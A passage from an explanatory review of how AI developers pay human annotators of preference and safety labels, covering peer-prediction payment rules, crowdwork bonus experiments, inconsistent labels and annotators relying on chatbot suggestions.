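Payment rules for several items don't fit comparisons of model outputs, because the comparisons are neither alike nor independent. Someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases its payments on this link.

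Take three answers to the question about the wine stain, which recommend blotting, bleach and baking soda. Annotator *i* compares blotting with bleach, annotator *j* compares baking soda with bleach, and annotator *k* compares baking soda with blotting. Each report *s* is +1 for the answer named first and −1 for the other. Annotator *i* earns

$$s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

This gives her a bonus for agreeing with *j* and a penalty for agreeing with *k*. If she thinks blotting beats bleach, she should expect baking soda to do better against bleach than against blotting, so *j* is more likely than *k* to report +1. Her expected bonus is therefore larger than her expected penalty if she reports +1.

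Suppose the three answers have Bradley-Terry scores of 2 for blotting, 1 for baking soda and 0 for bleach. Then *j* prefers baking soda 73 percent of the time and *k* prefers it 27 percent of the time. On average, annotator *i* earns 0.92 by choosing blotting and loses 0.92 by choosing bleach. If *j* and *k* both click the first answer without reading, the bonus and the penalty cancel.

Chen, Feng and Yu assume *strong stochastic transitivity*. If most people would prefer A to B and most would prefer B to C, then the share who prefer A to C is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry model has this property, so a developer that uses it to fit a reward model, as is usual, already makes this assumption implicitly. Chen, Feng and Yu also assume that all annotators draw their judgments from the same pattern of preferences, and that no answer looks better than another before anyone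 reads them.

Under these assumptions, honesty is a strict equilibrium. Among equilibria in which all annotators use the same strategy, it pays the most, tied only with the one in which everyone reverses every answer. Chen, Feng and Yu also prove that no essentially different payment based on three such reports would make honesty strictly best in every case where *j* is more likely than *k* to agree with *i*.

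The rule needs triangles of comparisons. A developer with a list of isolated pairs would have to add more comparisons, and *Carrot and Stick* gives a construction that can make the list up to six times as long. The extra labels are useful for training, so the money spent on them isn't all wasted.

To test the rule on real preferences, Chen, Feng and Yu calculated what it would have paid 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75 percent would have earned a positive amount, compared with only about half when everyone's answers were replaced with random choices. A person whose answers alone were replaced also tended to earn less. To keep the data close to their assumptions, Chen, Feng and Yu chose women of similar age, mostly from the same parts of Japan, who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. They report that the results held up with a looser selection. The test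 shows that real answers would have earned more than random ones, but it can't show how people would respond to the money, because nobody in the survey was working for this payment. The experiments in the next section address that question.

### Rankings and risk

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, propose a simpler method for developers who show each annotator several answers at once. Each annotator ranks the answers, then earns a point for every pair of answers that she and a colleague put in the same order and loses a point for every pair they order differently.

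This method again pays annotators simply for agreeing, but it avoids the problem with rare labels because, before anyone reads the answers, "A is better than B" is as likely as the reverse. A careful annotator therefore always has reason to expect a careful colleague to agree with her. The proof assumes that an annotator is more likely to judge any two answers in their true order than in the reverse order, whatever she thinks of the other answers. It allows annotators to differ in accuracy.

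The guarantee also holds for annotators who dislike risk. The earlier rules make honesty best on average, which may not be enough for an annotator who needs a minimum score to keep her job. Under this rule, if her colleagues are honest, ranking honestly gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as ranking dishonestly.

Paying annotators for agreeing with each other doesn't stop them all from submitting the same fixed ranking, which would earn full marks. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each annotator. Two people who always click the first answer will then agree only half the time and earn nothing on average.

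### Putting effort into the model

*Carrot and Stick* assumes that an annotator has already formed her judgment. Its model can probably handle a choice between reading and not reading, but Chen, Feng and Yu say that more than two levels of effort would need further assumptions. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan address this gap in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. In their model, an annotator chooses both how much effort to make and how truthfully to report, and her comparisons follow the assumptions developers use to fit reward models.

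Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan define three properties that a payment rule should have and propose a family of rules, *Acyclic Peer Agreement*, which they "hope to prove" can have all three. Going by the names, *Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility* should prevent annotators from settling on answers that ignore the content, and *ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility* should make honest reporting an equilibrium in some qualified sense. *Effort Competitiveness* presumably concerns whether harder work earns enough to be worthwhile.

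The paper therefore offers a research plan rather than an established guarantee. It was a poster at the *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, held in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2025) invited unpublished work in progress.

### When nobody else is reading

Kong acknowledges that no rule of this kind can make it worthwhile for one annotator to read carefully if nobody else does. Her careful labels would match her partners' blind clicks only by chance, so she would earn nothing for her effort. Blind clicking remains an equilibrium even under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, although it pays less than honest work.

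Suppose a unit under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is worth $5 and reading costs an annotator 50 cents. Before that cost, she expects to earn $1.02 with a careful partner and nothing with one who clicks at random, so reading is worthwhile only if at least 49 percent of her possible partners are careful. A new project whose annotators suspect one another of clicking at random may never reach that share. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations in which people gradually copy the strategies that pay best, and honesty was much more stable when it paid more than the alternatives. This helps a project that has started well, but a developer may still need gold questions or selective hiring to start it.

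Collusion is harder to deter because it can pay more than honesty. If annotators share a browser plug-in that assigns "safe" or "unsafe" to each item at random, they will match on every shared item but only half the time on different items. They each earn 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.2048 for honest work. At $5 a unit and with partners drawn at random, joining the ring pays better than careful work once the ring includes about 15 percent of the annotators.

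The usual reply is that such schemes are hard to organise, especially if the developer hides who is working with whom. Chen, Feng and Yu make a similar point about equilibria in which different people play different strategies. But the plug-in that Checco, Bates and Demartini described for finding gold questions could give out labels just as easily.

### The longer answer

Annotators can coordinate without communicating if they can all see the same easily spotted clue, for example by always picking the longer answer. Shuffling the order of the answers won't stop them, because it doesn't change which one is longer.

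Choosing answers by length pays well under the rule in *Carrot and Stick*, because comparisons by length are always transitive. If length is unrelated to quality, annotators who use this strategy each earn 0.67 on average without judging the content. Honest annotators comparing the three stain-removal answers would average half as much, 0.33 over the three possible pairs, because careful people sometimes disagree.

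The proofs don't cover this case because they assume that an annotator's only information about an item is the judgment the developer wants, apart from labels or positions that can be shuffled. Rephrasing every answer to the same length would remove length as a clue, but annotators might then rely on a confident tone or a bulleted list, and they would be judging the rephrased text instead of what the model wrote. A chatbot's verdict could also serve as a shared clue, and a later section covers a rule that discounts answers an AI could have supplied. Kong mentions another approach, which assumes that more sophisticated annotators know what less sophisticated ones believe. A developer could then in principle tell a careful judgment from a low-effort one, but it would have to trust that the assumption holds for its annotators.

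*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that a developer may do better without peer prediction if trusted people can check some of the work. The developer can instead pay an annotator for agreeing with the trusted evaluator on the checked items, and pay her for the rest whatever she answers. This gives stronger incentives with fewer checks than a large set of peer-prediction rules.

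Paying annotators to match their peers can make the developer's checks less effective, as the comparison of three answers shows. Suppose a unit is worth $2 and everyone else picks the longer answer. An annotator who does the same earns $1.33 per comparison. If she reads the answers instead, she earns nothing on average and spends effort worth 50 cents, so the prospect of a check must be worth $1.83 to change her mind. Without the peer payment, it would need to be worth only 50 cents.

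This argument doesn't help where the developer has no trusted evaluator, as with many questions of taste. When two responses are close, even rewarding agreement with an expert gives annotators little reason to read them, as the last section showed. Peer prediction seems most defensible for questions with no accepted expert, as long as annotators can't predict most of the answers from an easily spotted clue.

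### Annotators who really do disagree

On many such questions, people know how opinion divides. Suppose 70 percent of annotators rank three answers about gun control in one order and 30 percent in the opposite order, with the same score gaps as in the wine-stain example. Under the rule in *Carrot and Stick*, an annotator in the minority loses 0.37 on average if she honestly picks her side's favourite over its least favourite, but would gain 0.37 by pretending to agree with the majority.

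Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge this problem. Their guarantee assumes that everyone's tastes come from the same source, which they consider reasonable for the quality of model outputs but not for polarised political opinions. Like the distortion from a bonus for matching the developer's labels, this one matters when annotators serve, in Coyne's terms, as evidence of what a community thinks.

The Bayesian truth serum puts known minorities at less of a disadvantage. If everyone correctly predicts a split of 70 to 30, both answers earn log 1, which is zero. A dissenter then loses nothing by being honest, but no annotator earns anything extra by reading the answers they are judging.

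Kong's rule can even pay annotators who consistently disagree. If two annotators disagree on nearly every item, *ad* − *bc* tends to be negative in both groups, and the product is positive. A gun-control advocate and an opponent could therefore both earn money by reporting honestly. But if they agree about recipes and disagree about guns, and the developer mixes the topics in one batch, the agreements and disagreements can cancel, and both annotators earn almost nothing. To avoid this, the developer would need to sort the items by the kind of disagreement they provoke, which it may not know beforehand.

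Another reply is to make the pool larger and more varied. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls shared prior beliefs an unrealistic assumption and the method's biggest practical barrier. It gives a proof that a large and diverse pool is enough when participants' prior beliefs differ. This doesn't help in the gun-control example, because the dissenter knows the split and adding people in the same proportions leaves her equally outnumbered.

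A developer could instead match annotators with people who think like them. *Carrot and Stick* includes a version for social networks that pays people for agreeing with a friend and charges them for agreeing with a stranger. Chen, Feng and Yu tested it on records from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, asking whether each user listened to Lady Gaga. More than 76 percent would have earned a positive amount with their real answers, compared with about half when everyone answered at random. The rule requires only a record of who is friends with whom, but annotation companies rarely have one. If they grouped people by politics or religion instead, an annotator who disagreed with her own group would face the same pressure to hide it.

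## What happened when these payments were tried on people?

Researchers have mostly tested payments for quality on small online jobs, and the early results conflicted. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led people to do more tasks but did not improve their work. Harris found in 2011 that bonuses improved judgments of how relevant résumés were. The same year, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes and found little difference between them. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised trials on Mechanical Turk that explain much of the disagreement.

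### A dollar for finding typos

In the first trial, Ho and colleagues inserted 20 typos into an article and paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread it. After accepting the job, about a third of the workers were told they would get an extra dollar whatever they did. Another third were told they would get the dollar if they found 75 percent of the typos that other workers found, and the rest heard nothing about a bonus.

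The conditional bonus raised the average by 1.3 typos compared with no bonus. The unconditional dollar did equally well but cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents. Each additional typo cost about 77 cents with the unconditional dollar and 36 cents with the conditional bonus.

Ho and colleagues also told half the workers in each group that finding a single typo would guarantee them the 50 cents. This made the work worse. Workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos if they had the guarantee, and those with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer. The likely reason is that clients on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers her approval rating. Even a flat payment therefore depends partly on quality, or at least workers think so. Ho and colleagues write the worker's expected gain from work of quality *q* as

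$$p \Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b \Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

where *p* is the base pay, *b* is the bonus, *c(q)* is the cost of her effort, and the probabilities are her own guesses. The guarantee makes the first probability 1 for almost any quality, so the base pay no longer gives her a reason to be careful.

The same formula may explain why a higher flat payment improved proofreading but not the work in Mason and Watts's study. A worker who doesn't know what the client will accept has more to lose from rejection when the job pays better. Ho and colleagues point out that the tasks in earlier studies were often easy or came with instructions that may have shown people what was expected. A developer that promises to pay for every label may unknowingly remove an incentive for good work. A bonus may replace that incentive, since the guarantee made no significant difference to workers who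 could earn the conditional dollar.

### How large a bonus, and for what?

In further trials, Ho and colleagues varied the size of the bonus and the standard for earning it. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while a 50-cent bonus had most of the effect of a $1 bonus. This fits Shaw, Horton and Chen's weak results with a 3-cent bonus on a base of 30 cents. It also fits Yin and colleagues' finding that the size of the bonus made no difference, since their smallest bonus was already four times the base pay. Their study had no group without a bonus.

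Workers who had to find 25 percent of the typos that others found did about as well as those who had to find 75 percent, although the improvement at 25 percent could have been due to chance. Requiring 100 percent didn't clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up.

The wording had a larger effect. The article had 20 typos, so the 25 percent target required finding at most five. But workers told to find at least five typos found 1.9 fewer than workers told to find 25 percent, and somewhat fewer than workers with no bonus. The workers given the number may have thought five was enough. A developer that announces an exact pass mark for gold questions could have the same problem if the mark is low.

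### When trying harder doesn't help

A bonus also worked when people had to say whether pairs of images were identical. It failed on two other tasks. In one, 220 workers transcribed handwriting, and those without a bonus already got 95 percent of the words right, which left little room for improvement. In the other, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75 percent, but none of three bonus schemes raised it, apparently because the workers couldn't make out the words however hard they listened.

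Ho and colleagues call a task *effort-responsive* if people can do it better by trying harder. Using time as a measure of effort, they found that each additional minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos caught, but that time was not significantly associated with accuracy in either kind of transcription. They suggest that clients run a small pilot at a fixed wage and pay for performance only if slower workers do better. This pilot could mislead, since conscientious people may take longer and also do better for other reasons. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't prove cause.

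Annotation includes both kinds of task. Checking a drug dose against a reference is like proofreading, because an annotator who takes the time will catch more errors. Judging a diagnosis without medical training is more like transcribing an accent one can't follow, because extra effort doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Choosing the friendlier of two short answers probably takes one careful reading, so a bonus for a second would be wasted. The developer can run the suggested pilot only if it can already measure quality, so for preferences it would first need some gold questions or expert labels.

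### Peer prediction on Halloween

Ho and colleagues could check work by counting typos, whereas Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested payments based only on comparing people's reports with one another. Their game, also on Mechanical Turk, used a story about children visiting a house on Halloween. One type of house gives out M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and the rest of the candy is gummy bears. Each player privately receives one candy, then tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays her according to what she and the others claim.

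Under the first payment rule, a player who claims M&M's earns $1.50 if a randomly chosen partner claims them too and 10 cents otherwise. Claiming gummy bears earns $1.20 for a match and 30 cents otherwise. A player who has M&M's should think there is a 59 percent chance her partner has them too. If her partner is honest, she expects 92 cents for telling the truth and 67 cents for lying. But if everyone claims M&M's whatever they have, they all earn $1.50.

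Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. They couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Gao and colleagues tried three more payment rules of this kind, two designed to discourage uniform answers. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Players received a dollar plus a bonus equal to their average pay per round.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Result |
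|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games settled on "M&M's" and at most 5% on honesty |
| Matching pays equally for both candies | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games settled on "gummy bears" and fewer than 4% on honesty |
| Any player gains by breaking a unanimous answer | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty, and fewer than 5% on a three-to-one split |
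| Unanimous answers pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty, and fewer than 2% on a unanimous answer |
| Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | Not applicable | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

The results under the fourth rule are the most troubling for the theory in the last section, where several payment rules are meant to work because honesty pays more than blind agreement. Under this rule, honesty paid over three times as much as blind agreement, but only 16 percent of players were honest throughout. This may be partly because people couldn't work out what to do. Every player had gone through an 11-page tutorial and passed a quiz, but under the complicated third rule, more than half used a strategy close to random guessing.

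The game differs from annotation in ways that probably made dishonesty more common. Players kept the same partners and saw what those partners claimed, while a developer can change an annotator's partners and hide the partners' labels. Gao and colleagues also told players that false claims were acceptable, because Mechanical Turk workers tend to expect punishment for them.

The success of flat pay is also a poor guide to annotation. Players knew which candy they had without doing any work, so honesty was the easiest choice, whereas an annotator has to read two answers before she can report honestly. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may suit cases where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour, but their game didn't include such a case. Players on flat pay also saw no one else's claims, which may account for some of the difference.

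Other tests have been more favourable. In a 2012 study that Gao and colleagues describe, John and colleagues asked psychologists anonymously about questionable research practices, and more admitted to them when the Bayesian truth serum rewarded honesty. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, compared peer prediction with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, in a live online poll and report that peer prediction could perform about as well. Neither setting gave people a small, fixed group of partners to coordinate with round after round.

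Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca developed and tested a newer rule in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (2016). It pays 1/*R* − 1 units if two workers give the same label, where *R* is that label's share of reports across many tasks, and −1 if they differ. In the earlier example of safe and unsafe answers, a match on "unsafe" earns 2.85 units, and a match on the more common "safe" earns 0.35. If everyone always says "safe", *R* is 1 and they all earn nothing. This removes the reward that led Gao and colleagues' players to choose "M&M's", but the results of that study's fourth rule suggest that removing it may not be enough to make people honest.

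### No published test at a large developer

Nobody seems to have published a field trial of these payment rules or contracts at a large AI developer, though companies may have run some privately. Even outside the large companies, there is little evidence on preference and safety labels. The closest recent experiment appears to be Liu and colleagues' test of gold questions on Prolific, but it had no group without a bonus.

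A useful trial would randomly assign annotators to either a flat wage or a bonus scheme with the same average cost, then compare the groups on items they didn't know were checked, including close calls. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that bonuses would improve factual checks, but they are much weaker evidence about questions of taste, where a careful annotator may still have nothing definite to report.

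### Labels without opinions

Paying an annotator can motivate her to read, but she may still have no opinion to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't reflect any stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their own answers months earlier. Survey researchers call an answer with no real opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. People also form *constructed preferences*, views they put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

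Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets where annotators gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, one annotator saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The user had written "Hello", and the model had greeted the user and offered to help. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, an annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

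To count such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because it rests on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so an annotator could be right to score them far apart. In the other three pairs, the prompts meant the same thing, and 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

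Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be confusion about the task and 1 to be a genuine but unsettled view. They chose only inconsistent cases, so this doesn't mean that most labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on their own reading of the content. For example, they treated a large difference in scores for a greeting as a non-attitude because they saw nothing in the greeting to have a preference about.

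The inconsistency affects a developer's conclusions. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The less consistent annotators leaned towards leniency, so a developer can't assume that inconsistent labels will cancel out in a large enough sample.

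But the flips don't show that the new verdicts are better. An annotator who gives every prompt 100 without reading it is perfectly consistent, and one who thinks nearly everything is very harmful has little room to vary. Some close majorities would also flip if a developer removed the same number of people at random. Annotators who understand the question differently from the developer can also pass a consistency check, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "reassuring". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

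They also consider the simpler explanation that the annotators weren't paying attention, but reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear items. This only partly rules it out, since someone who skims can pass checks on obvious cases, as the discussion of gold questions showed. Paying people could help separate the two explanations. A developer could repeat items for two groups of annotators and offer one group a substantial bonus for accuracy on hidden expert-checked items. If the bonus made people's repeated answers agree more often, some of the inconsistency came from lack of effort. If they read more carefully but their answers agreed no more often, many of them probably had no settled view.

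The bonus shouldn't depend on consistency itself. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose monitoring annotators' self-consistency and using the result in their contracts. That could catch people who click at random, but it would also cost an honest annotator money when she has no stable preference. She could protect her pay by always choosing the longer answer. A paid "no preference" option would let her avoid this, but the developer would have to keep it from becoming the easiest way to get paid without reading.

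## What happens to incentives when annotators can use AI?

Most of the payment experiments in the last section took place before annotators could get a plausible label from a chatbot within seconds. Copying that label takes hardly more effort than guessing, but a copied label is right more often and harder to detect than a guess.

Annotators get AI labels in two ways. Some developers show the annotator a model's suggestion and pay her to correct its mistakes. These developers know what the AI suggested but can't see whether she checked it. In other cases, the developer wants the annotator's own judgment but she asks a chatbot without telling the developer, who therefore doesn't know which labels came from a machine.

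### Copying from a chatbot

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 about workers who use language models without saying so. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. The survey doesn't show how many workers use AI, but the paper cites two earlier studies on that question. One estimated that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. In the other, 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

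The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak signs of AI use. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style, and the same number mentioned unusually fast work. Thirty-one had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. Five of the ten who expected AI use but took no precautions were unsure what to do about it.

These signs are even less useful when annotators compare model outputs, because a click has no writing style and an annotator who copies a chatbot's choice can wait before clicking. Gold questions may not help much either. Liu and colleagues choose theirs from the pairs that are easiest for a reward model to predict, so a good chatbot would probably answer nearly all of them correctly.

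### Suggestions from the developer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when the task openly includes AI suggestions. In a pre-registered experiment, 410 annotators marked which themes appeared in quotations from community discussions. The main set had 200 quotations from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible themes. Five people read each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 as text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the screen.

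Unaided groups chose 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. Groups that saw the suggestions chose 81 to 87 percent of them, and telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase. Annotators who saw suggestions also took longer, spending 66 to 79 seconds on each quotation compared with 54 seconds for unaided annotators. Some of the extra time may have gone into rating the suggestions, which unaided annotators didn't have to do.

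The shift made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added themes, was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The themes found in the data changed too. Unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while those who saw text suggestions applied it to 19.

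The experiment can't show which labels were better, because many quotations have several reasonable readings. But a developer that wanted evidence of what people think would partly have been collecting GPT-4's choices. Paying for agreement would have made this harder to notice, because annotators who depended on the AI would have looked more reliable. The five annotators unanimously chose only 8 percent of GPT-4's themes when they worked unaided, but 38 percent when the interface highlighted them.

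### Why rare errors are expensive to catch

Schroeder and colleagues didn't vary the pay. Paying annotators for accuracy would give them a reason to check suggestions, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Bastani and Cachon described the problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). If the AI is almost always right, so is an annotator who accepts every suggestion, and careful checking barely raises her pay. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary from Wharton, where both work, a firm might rationally respond by delaying adoption of the AI, using the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

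Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result to a much wider range of payment rules. In their model, the AI's suggestion is wrong with probability *p*. In a simple case, an annotator who makes effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability *e*, and the effort costs her the equivalent of *e*²/2 dollars. Her label is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it. If she earns *R* dollars for each correct label, her expected gain is

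$$R\,[1 - p(1-e)] - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$$

This is largest when *e* = *Rp*. The developer must therefore set *R* to 0.5/*p* to get an effort of 0.5, which costs the annotator 12.5 cents.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct label | Share of labels correct | Expected pay per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.50 | 90% | $2.25 |
| 2% | $25 | 99% | $24.75 |
| 0.2% | $250 | 99.9% | $249.75 |

If the AI gets 2 percent of labels wrong, an annotator who never checks its labels would still earn $24.50 per label, so nearly all of the money rewards her for the AI's accuracy.

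Yin and colleagues prove two general lower bounds. The first covers linear rules, which add a fixed amount for each correct label, including rules that check only a random sample. If annotators care only about their average pay, sustaining a given level of effort requires an expected payment of at least

$$\frac{C}{p}$$

where *C* depends on the level of effort. The second bound covers any rule under which an extra correct label never lowers the annotator's pay, such as a bonus for passing a threshold. It also allows for annotators who dislike risk. The expected payment must then be at least

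$$\mu^{-1}\!\left(C \log \frac{1}{p}\right)$$

where μ(*w*) is the value she places on receiving *w* dollars, and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into dollars. For someone who cares only about average pay, this is simply *C* log(1/*p*). When the error rate falls from 20 to 2 percent, the first bound grows tenfold and the second only about 2.4 times, but both grow without limit as errors become rarer.

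Both theorems assume that annotators know the AI's error rate, that effort has diminishing returns, and that pay can't be negative. The last assumption matters a great deal. If the platform allowed fines, then at a 2 percent error rate the developer could pay the annotator 40 cents for each correct label and fine her $24.60 for each wrong one. The annotator would choose the same effort and earn only 15 cents on average.

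The proof of the second theorem also requires one payment rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. A developer that knows the error rate can do better with a rule designed for that rate. If the rate is 2 percent, the developer could offer about $41 for a batch of 50 labels, payable only if all 50 are correct. The annotator's best choice is again an effort of 0.5 on each item, and her expected pay is about 50 cents per label instead of $24.75. This is hardly practical, though, because the developer would have to verify every label, a diligent annotator would earn nothing on about 40 percent of batches, and the batches would have to get longer as the AI improved.

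Annotators may also misjudge how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time among projects. A larger AI improves the joint results if workers judge it correctly, but if they overestimate it, they can cut their effort so much that the results get worse.

### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose that the developer create errors for annotators to find. On a random share ρ of the items, it replaces the AI's suggestion with one it knows to be wrong, and it pays a bonus *b* for each planted error that the annotator corrects. In the simple case above, her best effort is

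$$e = \rho b$$

which doesn't depend on how often the AI itself makes mistakes. If the developer plants errors in 10 percent of items and offers a $5 bonus, she makes an effort of 0.5 and catches half of them. Her expected bonus is 25 cents per item, twice the cost of her effort.

An ordinary gold question is much less useful here, because an AI that is right 98 percent of the time would usually answer it for the annotator. But planted errors have drawbacks too. They take up a tenth of her work without producing new labels, and the developer needs to know the right answers to those items. If the AI errs 2 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the errors she encounters would be planted.

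Yin and colleagues tested the design by using it to estimate statistics from existing data. In one test, an AI predicted whether Americans approved of the candidates' messages after the 2020 election, and annotators corrected a sample of its predictions. In the other, they estimated the relationship between two properties of proteins. For the same precision, the design cost about 80 percent less than the alternatives in the first test and about 70 percent less in the second. But all the annotators were simulated, and they chose exactly the effort that the formula predicts. In a further simulation, they made only a quarter to three quarters of that effort, and the design still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. Nobody has yet shown that real annotators respond as the formula predicts.

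The design fails if annotators can recognise planted errors before doing any work, since they would correct those and accept everything else. Partial recognition only weakens it. An annotator's effort depends on how likely she thinks it is that an ordinary-looking item contains a planted error. If that probability falls from 10 to 8 percent, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Yin and colleagues simulated a reduction of the same proportion, and their design still did better than the alternatives.

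They suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people later corrected, because these look like any other AI output. The supply is limited, though, and a plug-in like the one Checco, Bates and Demartini described could flag repeated items. An annotator could also use her own chatbot and check only the suggestions that differ from its answers. She would then catch many planted errors with little effort but miss the mistakes that both models make, which are probably the ones the developer most needs her to find.

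Planting errors also only works on questions that have a wrong answer. A false drug dose works well, but when careful people split 55 to 45 between two answers, neither can be used as a planted error.

### A bonus for not taking the AI's word

Another approach is to pay people extra for working out the answer themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or put in the effort to solve the task herself. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and the effort of solving is as bad for her as losing 1 penny. She then does best to accept the AI's answer unless she is at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right than it is. A bonus for correct answers that she works out herself can remove this bias towards accepting. If she is right 80 percent of the time, the bonus would have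 to be 1.25 pence.

Holstein and colleagues tried such bonuses on 180 people from Prolific, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the task themselves. A third of them earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another third earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the task. The rest also earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 6 more for each task they solved correctly when the AI had low confidence. The most anyone could earn was the same in all three groups.

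| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every photograph paid participants who chose to solve a photograph themselves for any correct answer, even one that matched the AI's. Some participants openly exploited this, and one wrote of solving tasks to collect the bonus even when the AI's recommendation was correct. Some of the matching answers must have been honest agreement, but the practice was common enough that choosing to solve was a poor measure of independent thought. On photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, accuracy was 49.9 percent with no bonus, 48.2 percent with the bonus on every photograph and 57.3 percent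 with the targeted bonus.

Holstein and colleagues report that both changes in overall accuracy were statistically significant under a test that gives some participants more weight than others. These changes need replication because they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and 60 people per group would normally be far too few to detect differences that small. The changes in how often people accepted the AI's answer are much larger and more convincing.

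The targeted bonus also slowed participants down, and they reported a higher mental load. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of photographs completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the bonus on every photograph. A developer that pays for volume might therefore prefer the bonus on every photograph, which Holstein and colleagues advise against. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare errors, because they deliberately included many photographs that the AI got wrong.

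### Paying for what a chatbot can't supply

A developer can't target bonuses this way if it knows neither the right answers nor who is using AI. Peer prediction is the obvious alternative, but two annotators who copy the same chatbot will agree very often. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correlated agreement rule of Shnayder and colleagues so that this agreement earns nothing.

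The developer first has a chatbot label the items, then groups them by the chatbot's label and scores annotators separately within each group. With two labels, this works like Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, except that the items used for the deduction come from the same group as the item used for the payment.

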